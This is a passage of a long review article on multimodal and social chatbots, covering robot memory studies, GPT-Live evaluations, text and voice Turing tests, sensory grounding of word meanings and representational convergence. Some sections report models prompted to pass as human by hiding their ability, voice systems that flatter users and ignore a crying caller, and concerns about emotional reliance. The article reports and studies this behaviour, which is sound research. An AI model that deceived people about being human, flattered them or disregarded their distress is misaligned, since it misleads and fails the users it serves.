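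The record has no separate long-term memory. In *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave one to Sophia, a humanoid robot, along with speech, facial expressions and gestures. The robot stores facts about each user and retrieves them in later conversations. In one demonstration, it had to remember where a birthday present was and keep the location secret.

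Twenty people talked to the robot with different parts switched off. When its long-term memory was off, their rating of how well its replies followed from earlier events fell from 4.25 to 3.29 out of 5. When its camera was off, their rating of how appropriate its replies were fell from 4.34 to 2.90. Both parts evidently helped, but the participants followed scripts, which let the researchers include moments that called for memory or sight. The robot took 5.2 seconds on average to start replying.

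This is hard to compare with other robots. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots driven by language models and found that the research was largely exploratory and that set-ups and measures varied widely.

### Whose manners do the data contain?

Recordings of real people together are much harder to come by than simulated conversations. The largest collection of its kind is Meta's, described in *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025), and *FriendBench* took its clips from it. It contains 4,065 hours of conversation among 4,284 people, who talked in pairs, nearly always in the same room. Before each short conversation, the participants read prompts, some written by a Llama model. One prompt was to describe a time when someone had criticised them unfairly.

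Volunteers provided about two-thirds of the hours, split roughly evenly between strangers and people who knew each other. Actors improvised the rest, including behaviour that is rare in a laboratory or unfair to inflict on volunteers, such as bullying. A model trained on these scenes learns from acted behaviour, just as one trained on acted voices does.

The participants were adult native speakers of English, recorded in ten American cities. Those who took a personality test were more outgoing than Americans in general. Parents with their children made up 0.2% of the pairs who already knew each other. A moderator was always present and kept participants away from political arguments, descriptions of violence and anything else likely to cause undue discomfort. The recordings therefore mostly show how American adults behave when they know someone is watching. They are a poor guide to how families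 argue, or to how long a polite silence lasts in Finland or Japan.

The collection also contains far more behaviour than explanation. *DyaPlex* (2026) uses 3,435 hours of the collection to train a model that generates speech and body movements in response to a partner. But annotators' descriptions of what people seemed to be feeling, and why, cover only 4.7 hours. The participants' own accounts, which don't depend on how they looked to others, cover only 1.1 hours. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the conversations have timing errors, and some of these are also paired with the wrong prompt.

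### Which gains carried over?

The clearest transfer to new material came from the odd-one-out training. Garcia and Isik tested their encoder on videos of geometric shapes, without faces or bodies, that move as if interacting. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on 400 of these videos. The classifier was 81% accurate on 100 new videos, compared with 55% when it used the encoder from before the odd-one-out training. People agreed with each other about 83% of the time. The classifier needed labelled examples of the shapes, but the encoder had evidently learned something more general than how people look in short clips.

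GRASP's training carried over much less. Kim and colleagues tested their models on three other sets of questions about social videos, without further training.

| Model | GRASP's own test | MMSI (party games) | Online-MMSI (the same, without later context) | TVQA+ (television) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.3% to 50.4% | 59.7% to 60.1% | 55.9% to 56.0% | 71.9% to 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.0% to 52.6% | 61.6% to 62.1% | 55.2% to 56.9% | 70.6% to 70.9% |

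They describe gains of 0.1 to 1.7 points as generalisation, but gains that small mainly show that the training did no harm. Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same collections of videos, so their results don't show whether the method works elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama, and finished in 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that the training helps real users as well as simulated ones, at least with writing. But some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

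After training on programming, CollabLLM also asked for clarification more often on a new task, answering questions about short passages. It did so for 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and for 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well the model told the two kinds apart, of 0.66, compared with 0.32 before training. GPT-4o, without this training, had a d′ of 0.69 and asked for clarification on only 4.4% of the clear questions. CollabLLM had therefore learned to recognise ambiguity about as well as GPT-4o, but it had also become much more inclined to ask.

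## Does a natural voice or a body make a chatbot more capable, or only seem so?

People who wrote with CollabLLM were more satisfied and finished sooner, so their good impression matched a real improvement. But when a chatbot has a natural voice or a body, people's impression of it can differ from its actual ability. A microphone or camera gives a chatbot information it would otherwise lack. A loudspeaker, an animated face or a well-timed "mhm" adds no information, but it may change how clever or attentive people think the chatbot is.

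Researchers can separate the effects of a chatbot's model from those of its manner by changing one and keeping the other the same. Product launches usually change both at once.

### What people preferred in GPT-Live

OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode, its older turn-based system, in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Participants preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2%, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. The questions covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and how natural the conversation felt. The result is good evidence that people found GPT-Live more pleasant to talk to, but the comparison didn't measure whether its answers were right.

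Other tests did measure whether the answers were correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% and Advanced Voice Mode 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% and Advanced Voice Mode 0.7%. GPT-Live-1 was on its highest reasoning setting, which passes difficult questions to GPT-5.5 in the background.

These gains give users better answers to hard questions, but they don't show that listening while speaking made the voice model more capable, because OpenAI could in principle have connected the older voice to GPT-5.5 too. A score for GPT-Live working alone would help separate the effect of listening while speaking from that of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not include one in its announcement. In the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the models, OpenAI acknowledges that they are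 less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, published scores for its system with and without the background model.

The preference figures have a similar problem, because GPT-Live had better timing, remastered voices and a stronger underlying model, and any of these could explain why people preferred it. OpenAI also compared GPT-Live only with its own earlier product.

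### Changing the model behind a robot's face

In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*, Volf and Frederiksen (2026) varied the model behind a robot while keeping the robot's manner much the same. The robot was an animated face on a laptop. It blinked, smiled, followed the person by camera and spoke in a synthetic voice. Nineteen people aged 18 to 58 each had three two-minute conversations with it, one with each of three sizes of Qwen3-VL model (4, 8 and 30 billion parameters), in random order. All three models were told to be friendly and funny and to keep most replies under two sentences.

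After each conversation, participants rated the robot on qualities such as intelligence, understanding and humour, using a seven-point scale, and at the end they ranked the three robots. They showed no significant preference for the largest model and did not rate it significantly more intelligent or natural than the smallest.

With only 19 participants, the study could have detected a difference only if it was large. In a simple vote between two robots, at least 15 participants would have had to choose the same one for the result to be unlikely to occur by chance. The instructions also gave the larger model little chance to do better, since small talk in one or two sentences rarely requires much knowledge or reasoning. Volf and Frederiksen accept that larger models might do better in longer conversations or practical tasks.

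Each model also had its own face colour, the same for every participant, so a preference for one colour could have hidden or exaggerated a difference between models. Response speed probably mattered less. In a separate test, the models took 2.0 to 2.7 seconds to produce a reply, and the 8-billion-parameter model was the slowest.

Participants who used AI more often tended to rank the largest model higher for intelligence, with a correlation of about 0.6. Experienced users may notice differences that others miss. But Volf and Frederiksen treat this correlation as exploratory, and it would need to be replicated in a new group before anyone relied on it.

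The study suggests that a two-minute chat is a poor way to judge a model's ability. Nobody talked to the same models without a face, so the study doesn't show that the face made the small model seem cleverer.

### When people sound like machines

*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) used a physical robot that could drive up to people, follow their head movements and take a package from them. GPT-4o-mini chose the robot's words for half of the 34 participants, and a hidden person typed them for the other half. Each participant asked the robot for information about a university building and decided whether to hand over a package. They did each task once with the robot moving around and once with it staying in place, and after each conversation they said whether they thought a person or an AI was in control.

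Participants were right in 71 of 136 cases (52%), no better than guessing, but the breakdown shows that the AI did not pass for a person.

| In control | Judged human | Judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 18 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 53 |

People answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, whether an AI or a person was in control. Their d′ was only about 0.14, so they could barely tell the two apart. The study is therefore better evidence that people can be mistaken for machines than that the machine seemed human.

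The set-up encouraged this. Both operators spoke through the same synthetic voice, and the human operators had instructions to stick to a document. Hriscu and colleagues also delayed the model's replies to imitate typing. The delay was one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, or about 13 seconds for 40 characters. Participants gave slowness as a reason 70 times when they answered "AI" and 20 times when they answered "human". Whether the robot moved around did not affect their accuracy. A body evidently doesn't make a speaker seem human if the voice and timing are wrong, though the study did not test a version without a body.

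### What manner alone can achieve

The clearest evidence about manner comes from text. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with undergraduates and paid online participants. Interrogators had five minutes to message the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen.

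Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and information about the game. The other set added a persona, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The published paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a 15-minute version of the game with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

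| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1, basic instructions | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% | – |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human, without changing the model or giving it any new ability to reason. The model also mattered, because GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMA-3.1 with the same persona. A model needs considerable skill with language to keep up a character for five minutes.

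Seeming human is also different from seeming capable. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style as the reason for their choice. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that one of the two conversation partners didn't know something an AI would know. To pass as human, a model therefore has to hide some of its ability. A few interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

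Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than the real person it was up against. Their argument would be more convincing if the people had received similar coaching. The researchers point out that human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes more narrowly that models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do it.

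### The test by voice

A voice gives listeners more to judge a chatbot by. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, including ChatGPT's GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 players heard these recordings mixed with conversations between people and judged whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems human 7% to 31% of the time, and real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

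These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the text test. Players heard one recording at a time and couldn't ask questions, whereas interrogators in the text test could question a person and a machine side by side. The systems were also at a disadvantage because none had the persona that helped GPT-4.5, although some received a role such as the speaker's mother.

But the researchers made the task easier for the systems in some ways. They evened out the pauses between speakers, left out many human conversations that contained interruptions, and removed recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI. Even with timing largely removed from the comparison, the systems rarely passed.

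Li and colleagues then had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems came close to people on logic, memory within the conversation and pronunciation. They did worse on intonation, emotion and hesitations such as "um", and they flattered and apologised too much. One called a speaker's plan to spend five days in Korea "absolutely amazing". Synthetic conversations read from a script passed more often than most of the live systems, which suggests that the sound of the voice was only part of the problem.

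The players' verdicts date from September 2025 or earlier, before GPT-Live and the other full-duplex systems of 2026, so newer voices may pass far more often. Companies have begun to publish their own measures of how human a voice model seems, such as the one in Hume's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*. Hume predicts there that people will choose models that understand and respond like humans, but it has a commercial interest in that prediction because it offers to test other companies' voice models. A high score for human quality would also be little evidence that a model's answers were correct.

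### Is the social behaviour an illusion?

A natural voice can mislead people about what the system has noticed. A researcher quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* describes a simulated emergency call in which a crying caller insisted that everything was fine and GPT-Realtime-2 ended the call. When asked directly, such systems could mostly recognise that a speaker sounded distressed, but they acted on the speaker's words. Telling them to pay attention to the voice helped only partly and inconsistently.

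Ana Paiva, who works on social robots at the University of Lisbon, argues that current AI systems give the illusion of being social but lack the basic capabilities for it. She considers this dangerous because people now treat chatbots as doctors, close friends and romantic partners. She wants developers to be open about these limits and to build four capabilities: social perception, social reasoning, social memory and prosociality (acting for the good of others).

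One reply is that a system's social behaviour should be judged by how it helps people. Justine Cassell argues along these lines in *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where the aim of evoking natural social interaction is to help people and machines work together. If a tutoring system's "mhm" encourages a learner to finish a sentence, it is useful whether or not the system has anything like human attention.

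This reply works best where someone can measure the benefit, as with the writers who worked faster with CollabLLM, and is weaker where the benefit depends on what people believe about the system. *The Artificial-Empathy Paradox* (Perry, 2025) reports that people respond well to empathy from an AI until they realise it is artificial. Comforting words may lose much of their value for a person who wants to be cared about once that person knows they came from a chatbot.

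Paiva's claim that the capabilities are missing is too broad for the best current models, which reason well about other people's beliefs, at least in text. Her warning about the illusion is more convincing. If the woman with the wedding speech hears a warm "take your time", she will reasonably assume that the chatbot detected the shaking in her voice, when it may have detected only the silence. The woman's mistake would matter little, but the caller in the emergency test needed a system that acted on the crying.

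### Emotional reliance on GPT-Live

A chatbot that seems to care may also encourage people to depend on it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told a panel covered by the Harvard Gazette (2026) that making chatbots seem empathetic may be good business, but that constant validation has a downside. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI tested for part of this risk by scoring the models' replies to prompts that might involve emotional reliance, on a scale where 1.00 was the best score.

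| Prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The new models did much better on the synthetic prompts, which OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted to speech. On recordings from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored slightly worse than the older model (0.82 versus 0.88), and the mini version scored the same as the older model. OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant but doesn't give the number of prompts.

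The lack of improvement on real prompts is more worrying than the small drop. OpenAI built that test around cases that older models had handled imperfectly, which should have made it easier for a new model to improve. OpenAI attributes the result to real conversations often being longer and more ambiguous, and to some users who keep pushing for an unsafe reply. It warns that success on synthetic prompts may not carry over to actual use.

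Testers also looked for weaknesses by hand, starting with versions that had no safety training. OpenAI then prioritized problems including emotional reliance, sexual content and self-harm. In later rounds, testers found that the fixes worked.

None of this measures whether people come to depend on GPT-Live. A model could give an acceptable reply every time and still be so pleasant to talk to that a lonely user stops phoning friends. To find out, researchers would have to follow users for weeks or months, ideally comparing people assigned to the new voice with people who kept the old one. At launch, when more than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, OpenAI said it was introducing longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance.

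## Does learning from images and sound improve what a model knows and how it reasons?

A camera helps a chatbot answer questions about what is in front of it, but learning from images and sound might also help it answer questions that involve neither. If text leaves gaps in a model's understanding of the world, as Harnad and Bisk and colleagues suspected, training on images and sound should fill some of them and improve the model's performance on purely written tasks. For example, it might get better at judging from a written description whether a wardrobe will fit round the bend in a staircase.

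To test fairly whether images improve a model's knowledge and reasoning, researchers need two models of the same size, one trained on text and the other on text and images. They then test both on text alone. Training on images takes computing time, so researchers must also choose whether to give both models the same text or the same total amount of training. Using the same text shows whether images add anything. With the same total training, images displace some text, so the comparison shows whether they help more than the text they replace.

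Researchers can rarely make either comparison with the leading models. Developers seldom publish a matching version without images, and a company's newer model usually also differs from its older one in size, training text and later training.

Even a fair comparison between text-only and grounded models can miss what text leaves out. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers can't measure any difference between the two, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters. But in *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott points out that a written test can include only what people can put into words, and a model could in principle learn the answers from other text. A tie therefore shows only that text was enough for that test. A clear win for the model trained on images would be more informative.

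### What text already supplies

Text contains a good deal of sensory information. For example, language models can reproduce the colours that people associate with adjectives, according to *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025).

People who have been blind from birth also know a lot about colour. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* traces the evidence back to the 1980s. Blind people's judgements of which colours are most alike vary more than sighted people's, but often correlate closely with them. In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues asked both groups to name a common colour for various objects, and to say how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Sighted people agreed with each other about the specific colours more than blind people did. The groups did equally well on the second question, and both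 judged that two fire engines were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers.

Almost all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white for camouflage in the snow. Some blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat, which is a sensible reason for an Arctic animal to have black fur, even though the colour is wrong.

These results show that people can learn about colour without sight, but not that a model can learn everything from text, because a blind person can still handle a strawberry and ask somebody about it. Kim and colleagues also argue that people fit what they hear into theories about causes, whereas text-analysis programs pick up patterns among words. That argument was about the programs of the time, so the contrast may be weaker for current models.

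How much a model can learn from text also depends on the language. English speakers name what they see much more consistently than what they smell, but Trott cites research on the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer community, who name smells as consistently as sights. Faces are hard for most people to describe, and even after reading a paragraph about a character's face in a novel, a reader may not be able to pick that person out of a crowd.

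Training a model on more text about the visible world doesn't necessarily improve its visual reasoning. In an example from *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), five models trained with different shares of such text answered a question about colour constancy, the tendency of objects to keep the same apparent colour under different light. The model with a 25% share answered correctly, while models with larger shares gave wrong answers and flawed explanations. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single question.

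### How models rate 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, the best-known comparison of text-only and visually trained models, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 English words on 18 features. Seven features were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting the word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. The researchers compared the models' ratings with two existing sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. Because the models replied that they had no body, the researchers asked them how "human beings" experience each thing.

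The models' ratings of pleasantness correlated strongly with people's, at 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.78 for PaLM and 0.87 for Gemini. Correlations were generally weaker for the senses and actions. Even GPT-4 reached only 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm.

The researchers also compared each model with individual people. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than people agreed with each other.

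| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues then asked whether GPT-4 and Gemini had improved most on the features most closely related to sight. For each feature, they correlated people's ratings with their ratings of visual experience. The correlation was strong for how easily people can imagine a thing (0.69) and almost zero for taste (0.01). These correlations accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of that in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

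This pattern is consistent with images helping, but it is weak evidence because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images. In the comparison with individuals, the gap also shrank from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05 on taste and from 2.26 to 0.30 on smell. Pictures don't convey taste or smell, so some of the improvement probably came from a generally better model. Gemini had images too, yet it fell short of people on every sensory feature.

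Xu and colleagues report that in a later check, DeepSeek-V3 rated words about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further support for their view that language models struggle with sensory features. But DeepSeek-V3 handles only text, so if it does match GPT-4, images can't be necessary for reaching that level.

Training on human ratings can also narrow the gap without perceptual input. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' other sensory ratings. The models may already have contained much of the relevant information but not been trained to express it on a scale.

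Finally, a rating is a narrow measure of knowledge. A model that misjudges how much people experience flowers by touch may still know that roses have thorns. The study is good evidence that text-trained models describe the sensory side of words less accurately than the emotional side, but it provides much less evidence about whether images would improve their reasoning.

### Training on a child's share of experience

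Controlled comparisons are easier with small models. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and transcripts of what people said to the child. The model learned by matching frames with the words that accompanied them, much as CLIP does. Given a word such as "ball", it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

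This showed that a model can connect words to objects using a realistic sample of a child's experience. But each question involved pictures, so the result doesn't show whether seeing balls improved the model's use of the word "ball" in text. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) has since introduced a wider benchmark for learning from such first-person video.

The BabyLM Challenge comes closer to the fair comparison. Since 2023 it has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a person might encounter while growing up. For its image track, the organisers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions with 2.9 million images. The table shows 2025 results from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The human-likeness score measures, among other things, whether people take longer to read words that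 the model rates as unlikely.

| Model | What it learned from | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, mixed version | Text | 62.7 | 24.2 | – |
| GPT-2 | Text | 55.4 | 17.1 | – |
| Flamingo | Text and images | 55.8 | 4.1 | 49.3 |
| GIT | Text and images | 54.7 | 7.6 | 49.7 |
| BitMar | Text and images | 49.0 | −9.3 | 26.7 |
| BLM | Text and feedback from another model | 54.4 | 20.8 | – |

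BitMar, the only outside entry in the image track, did worse on every measure than both of the organisers' baselines, Flamingo and GIT. No entry beat the image baselines in 2024 either.

Flamingo and GIT did about as well as GPT-2 on language tasks, so images neither clearly helped nor harmed their performance. But the models also differ in design and training text. Half of the text used to train Flamingo and GIT was captions; GPT-2 was trained on conversation, subtitles and children's stories instead. The captions may explain why Flamingo and GIT were less human-like. The challenge also tested world knowledge, which perception ought to improve, but no model scored much above the 50% expected from guessing, so the test can't show whether images help.

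The weak results may also reflect the track's design. Participants received images that an encoder had already converted into vectors, and a paper at the 2025 workshop argued that this limited their models' performance. The paper's own models beat the baselines by varying how much they relied on the image from word to word.

The organisers closed the image track for the 2026 round because it had attracted too few entries and none had outperformed the baselines (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Researchers may still train on images, but their models now compete in the main tracks, with the same word limits and language-only tests as models trained only on text. This makes the competition a more direct test of whether images help with language.

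### When pictures helped with text

Two studies from 2026 found that training on images improved performance on tasks that contained no images. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), researchers continued training two copies of a language model on the same scientific documents. One copy received the pages as images, and the other received text extracted from them by software. Both copies then had the same final training. The copy trained on page images did better on written questions about science.

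This comparison is well matched, but it doesn't show that seeing the world improves a model's reasoning. Page images preserve the layout of formulas, tables and diagrams, which text extraction can garble or drop, so the model may simply have had a more accurate copy of the documents.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used a much simpler task. A small model read a list of shapes and their colours and had to retrieve one of them. The researchers then trained it further on the same task with pictures instead of lists, and later with a mixture of both. No list or picture in training had more than eight objects. On written tests with longer lists, the model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 69.5%.

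Items in a list have an order, so a model can track their positions instead of linking each colour to its shape. This shortcut fails when the list gets longer, and it is less useful for pictures because the objects in them have no fixed order. However, the lower figure comes from the model before its extra training, so these two numbers alone don't separate the effect of pictures from the effect of more training.

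In both studies, the benefit apparently came from the form of the images rather than from knowledge of how things look. That could still be valuable to developers, but it isn't the benefit that critics of text-only models predicted.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Another reason images might add little is that models may end up representing the world in much the same way whatever they learn from. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as models trained on text and models trained on images grow more capable, their representations (the vectors they compute for each input) become more alike.

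A text vector and an image vector may have different lengths and nothing obvious in common, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, a vision model finds the k pictures most similar to the picture, Nᵥ(i), and a language model finds the k captions most similar to the caption, Nₜ(i). The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

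sᵢ = |Nᵥ(i) ∩ Nₜ(i)| / k

The overall score is the average over all pairs. With k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) got 0.135 for one pair of models, so the lists shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues had found that the score is higher for more capable language models.

Koepke and colleagues argue that this shows agreement only about broad categories. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain just a few cars, so both models will list them as neighbours of any other car. Among millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models,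 still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't push every score towards zero.

If k grows with the collection, so that each neighbourhood always contains 1% of it, the score stays stable. But 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000, and two models' neighbourhoods of that size can overlap just because both models place vehicles near other vehicles.

Longer captions did not close the gap. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. This suggests that the two kinds of model organise details differently, even when the captions include them.

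Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raise a statistical problem. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even if the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and found the score τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

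s′ = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If shuffled data often reached 0.30, for example, an observed score of 0.40 would shrink to (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.14. After this correction, measures of overall similarity largely lost their upward trend. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods also contained about 1% of a small collection, so they too reflect broad categories.

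The newest test gives the hypothesis some support. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between similarity to a vision model and general knowledge was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. The correlation was still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than detail. Similarity to a vision model did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical problems.

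Herbst and colleagues also compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't resolve the objection about broad categories. Some of their separately trained models scored higher than CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, so a high score evidently doesn't mean that a language model can interpret a picture.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) defends the claim that vision and language models converge, including on finer distinctions. It allows several captions for each picture and several pictures for each caption, and finds that the models' shared structure reflects subtle differences that people also notice. When Koepke and colleagues allowed multiple matches, the standard score fell, but they attribute the drop to a limitation of the score.

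Researchers also disagree about whether larger models would close the gap. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear transformation can fully align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this mismatch to the data and so expect it to persist at any scale. They also find that systems built from better-aligned parts make fewer of the known errors.

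*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) attributes the mismatch between language and vision models more to the training method than to the data. It proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, under certain conditions, mainly that each model learns from pairs of inputs that reflect the same underlying states of the world. Predicting the next word doesn't meet this condition. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained with a more suitable method, matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. If this explanation is right, text contains more of the structure it shares with images than ordinary language models extract.

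Neither side has shown what convergence would mean for reasoning. Two models might organise pictures and captions differently and still answer every written question equally well. When two models do place the same items close together, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the measured similarity could reflect accidental correlations. It recommends looking at what a model can do with its representations, which the comparisons of trained models try to measure.

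### Which tasks benefit?

Perception seems most likely to help with concrete words. Trott describes a 2018 study in which a model could use both text and images to predict which words people find similar. It did best when it relied mainly on images for concrete words and mainly on text for abstract ones. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, and the 2018 study avoids their problem of comparing two different commercial models.

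Training on images has helped models with science questions and long lists, though probably not by teaching them about the physical world. The small BabyLM models show no measurable benefit in grammar or general language ability. The evidence on mathematics is only indirect.

None of these studies gives a clear answer about the wardrobe on the staircase. BabyLM's models are too weak for its test of world knowledge to be informative, and Xu and colleagues asked for ratings, not predictions about physical events. The studies also provide little evidence about sound. Koepke and colleagues compared language models with an audio encoder and found that stronger language models were no more similar to it than weaker ones. This may be because the audio captions were very short. The experiment also didn't test whether learning from sound improves a model's reasoning.

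### Is there a similar test for social experience?

A comparable social experiment would give two models the same text, let only one interact with people, and then test both on written questions, such as whether a remark would hurt someone. BabyLM's interaction track, introduced in 2025, has part of this design, since it lets a small model learn from a larger model's responses to its writing as well as from text. In BLM, the winning entry, the small model continued stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity.

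BLM scored slightly below GPT-2 on language tasks and slightly above it on human-likeness. According to Gul and colleagues, no entry in the interaction track outperformed the models in the main text track, and the organisers have since merged the two tracks. But this was a test of feedback on prose. Llama could give a story a lower score for being dull, but its feedback couldn't include social reactions such as taking offence, misunderstanding a joke or bringing up an earlier quarrel.

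Another approach is to train models on the language that adults use with children. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared this language with Wikipedia text in English, French and German, and found no consistent advantage for learning grammar. But a model that only reads transcripts of these conversations doesn't get replies to anything it says.

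Benefits from images and sound may be easier to find in conversation than in grammar. Charpentier and colleagues highlight a study of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the usual expectations of conversation, such as being relevant and truthful. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. But the children had spent years both talking with people and seeing, hearing and handling things, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of experience made the difference.

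## Would perception and social awareness change the verdict on machine intelligence?

If a chatbot could see, hear and read people as well as an attentive friend can, the case for calling it intelligent would be much stronger under some definitions of intelligence and hardly any stronger under others. Some researchers score a system on a list of human abilities, while others look at the hardest problems it can solve. Some linguists and philosophers ask whether its words refer to anything, and some neuroscientists think intelligence requires something like a living body.

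### A profile of abilities

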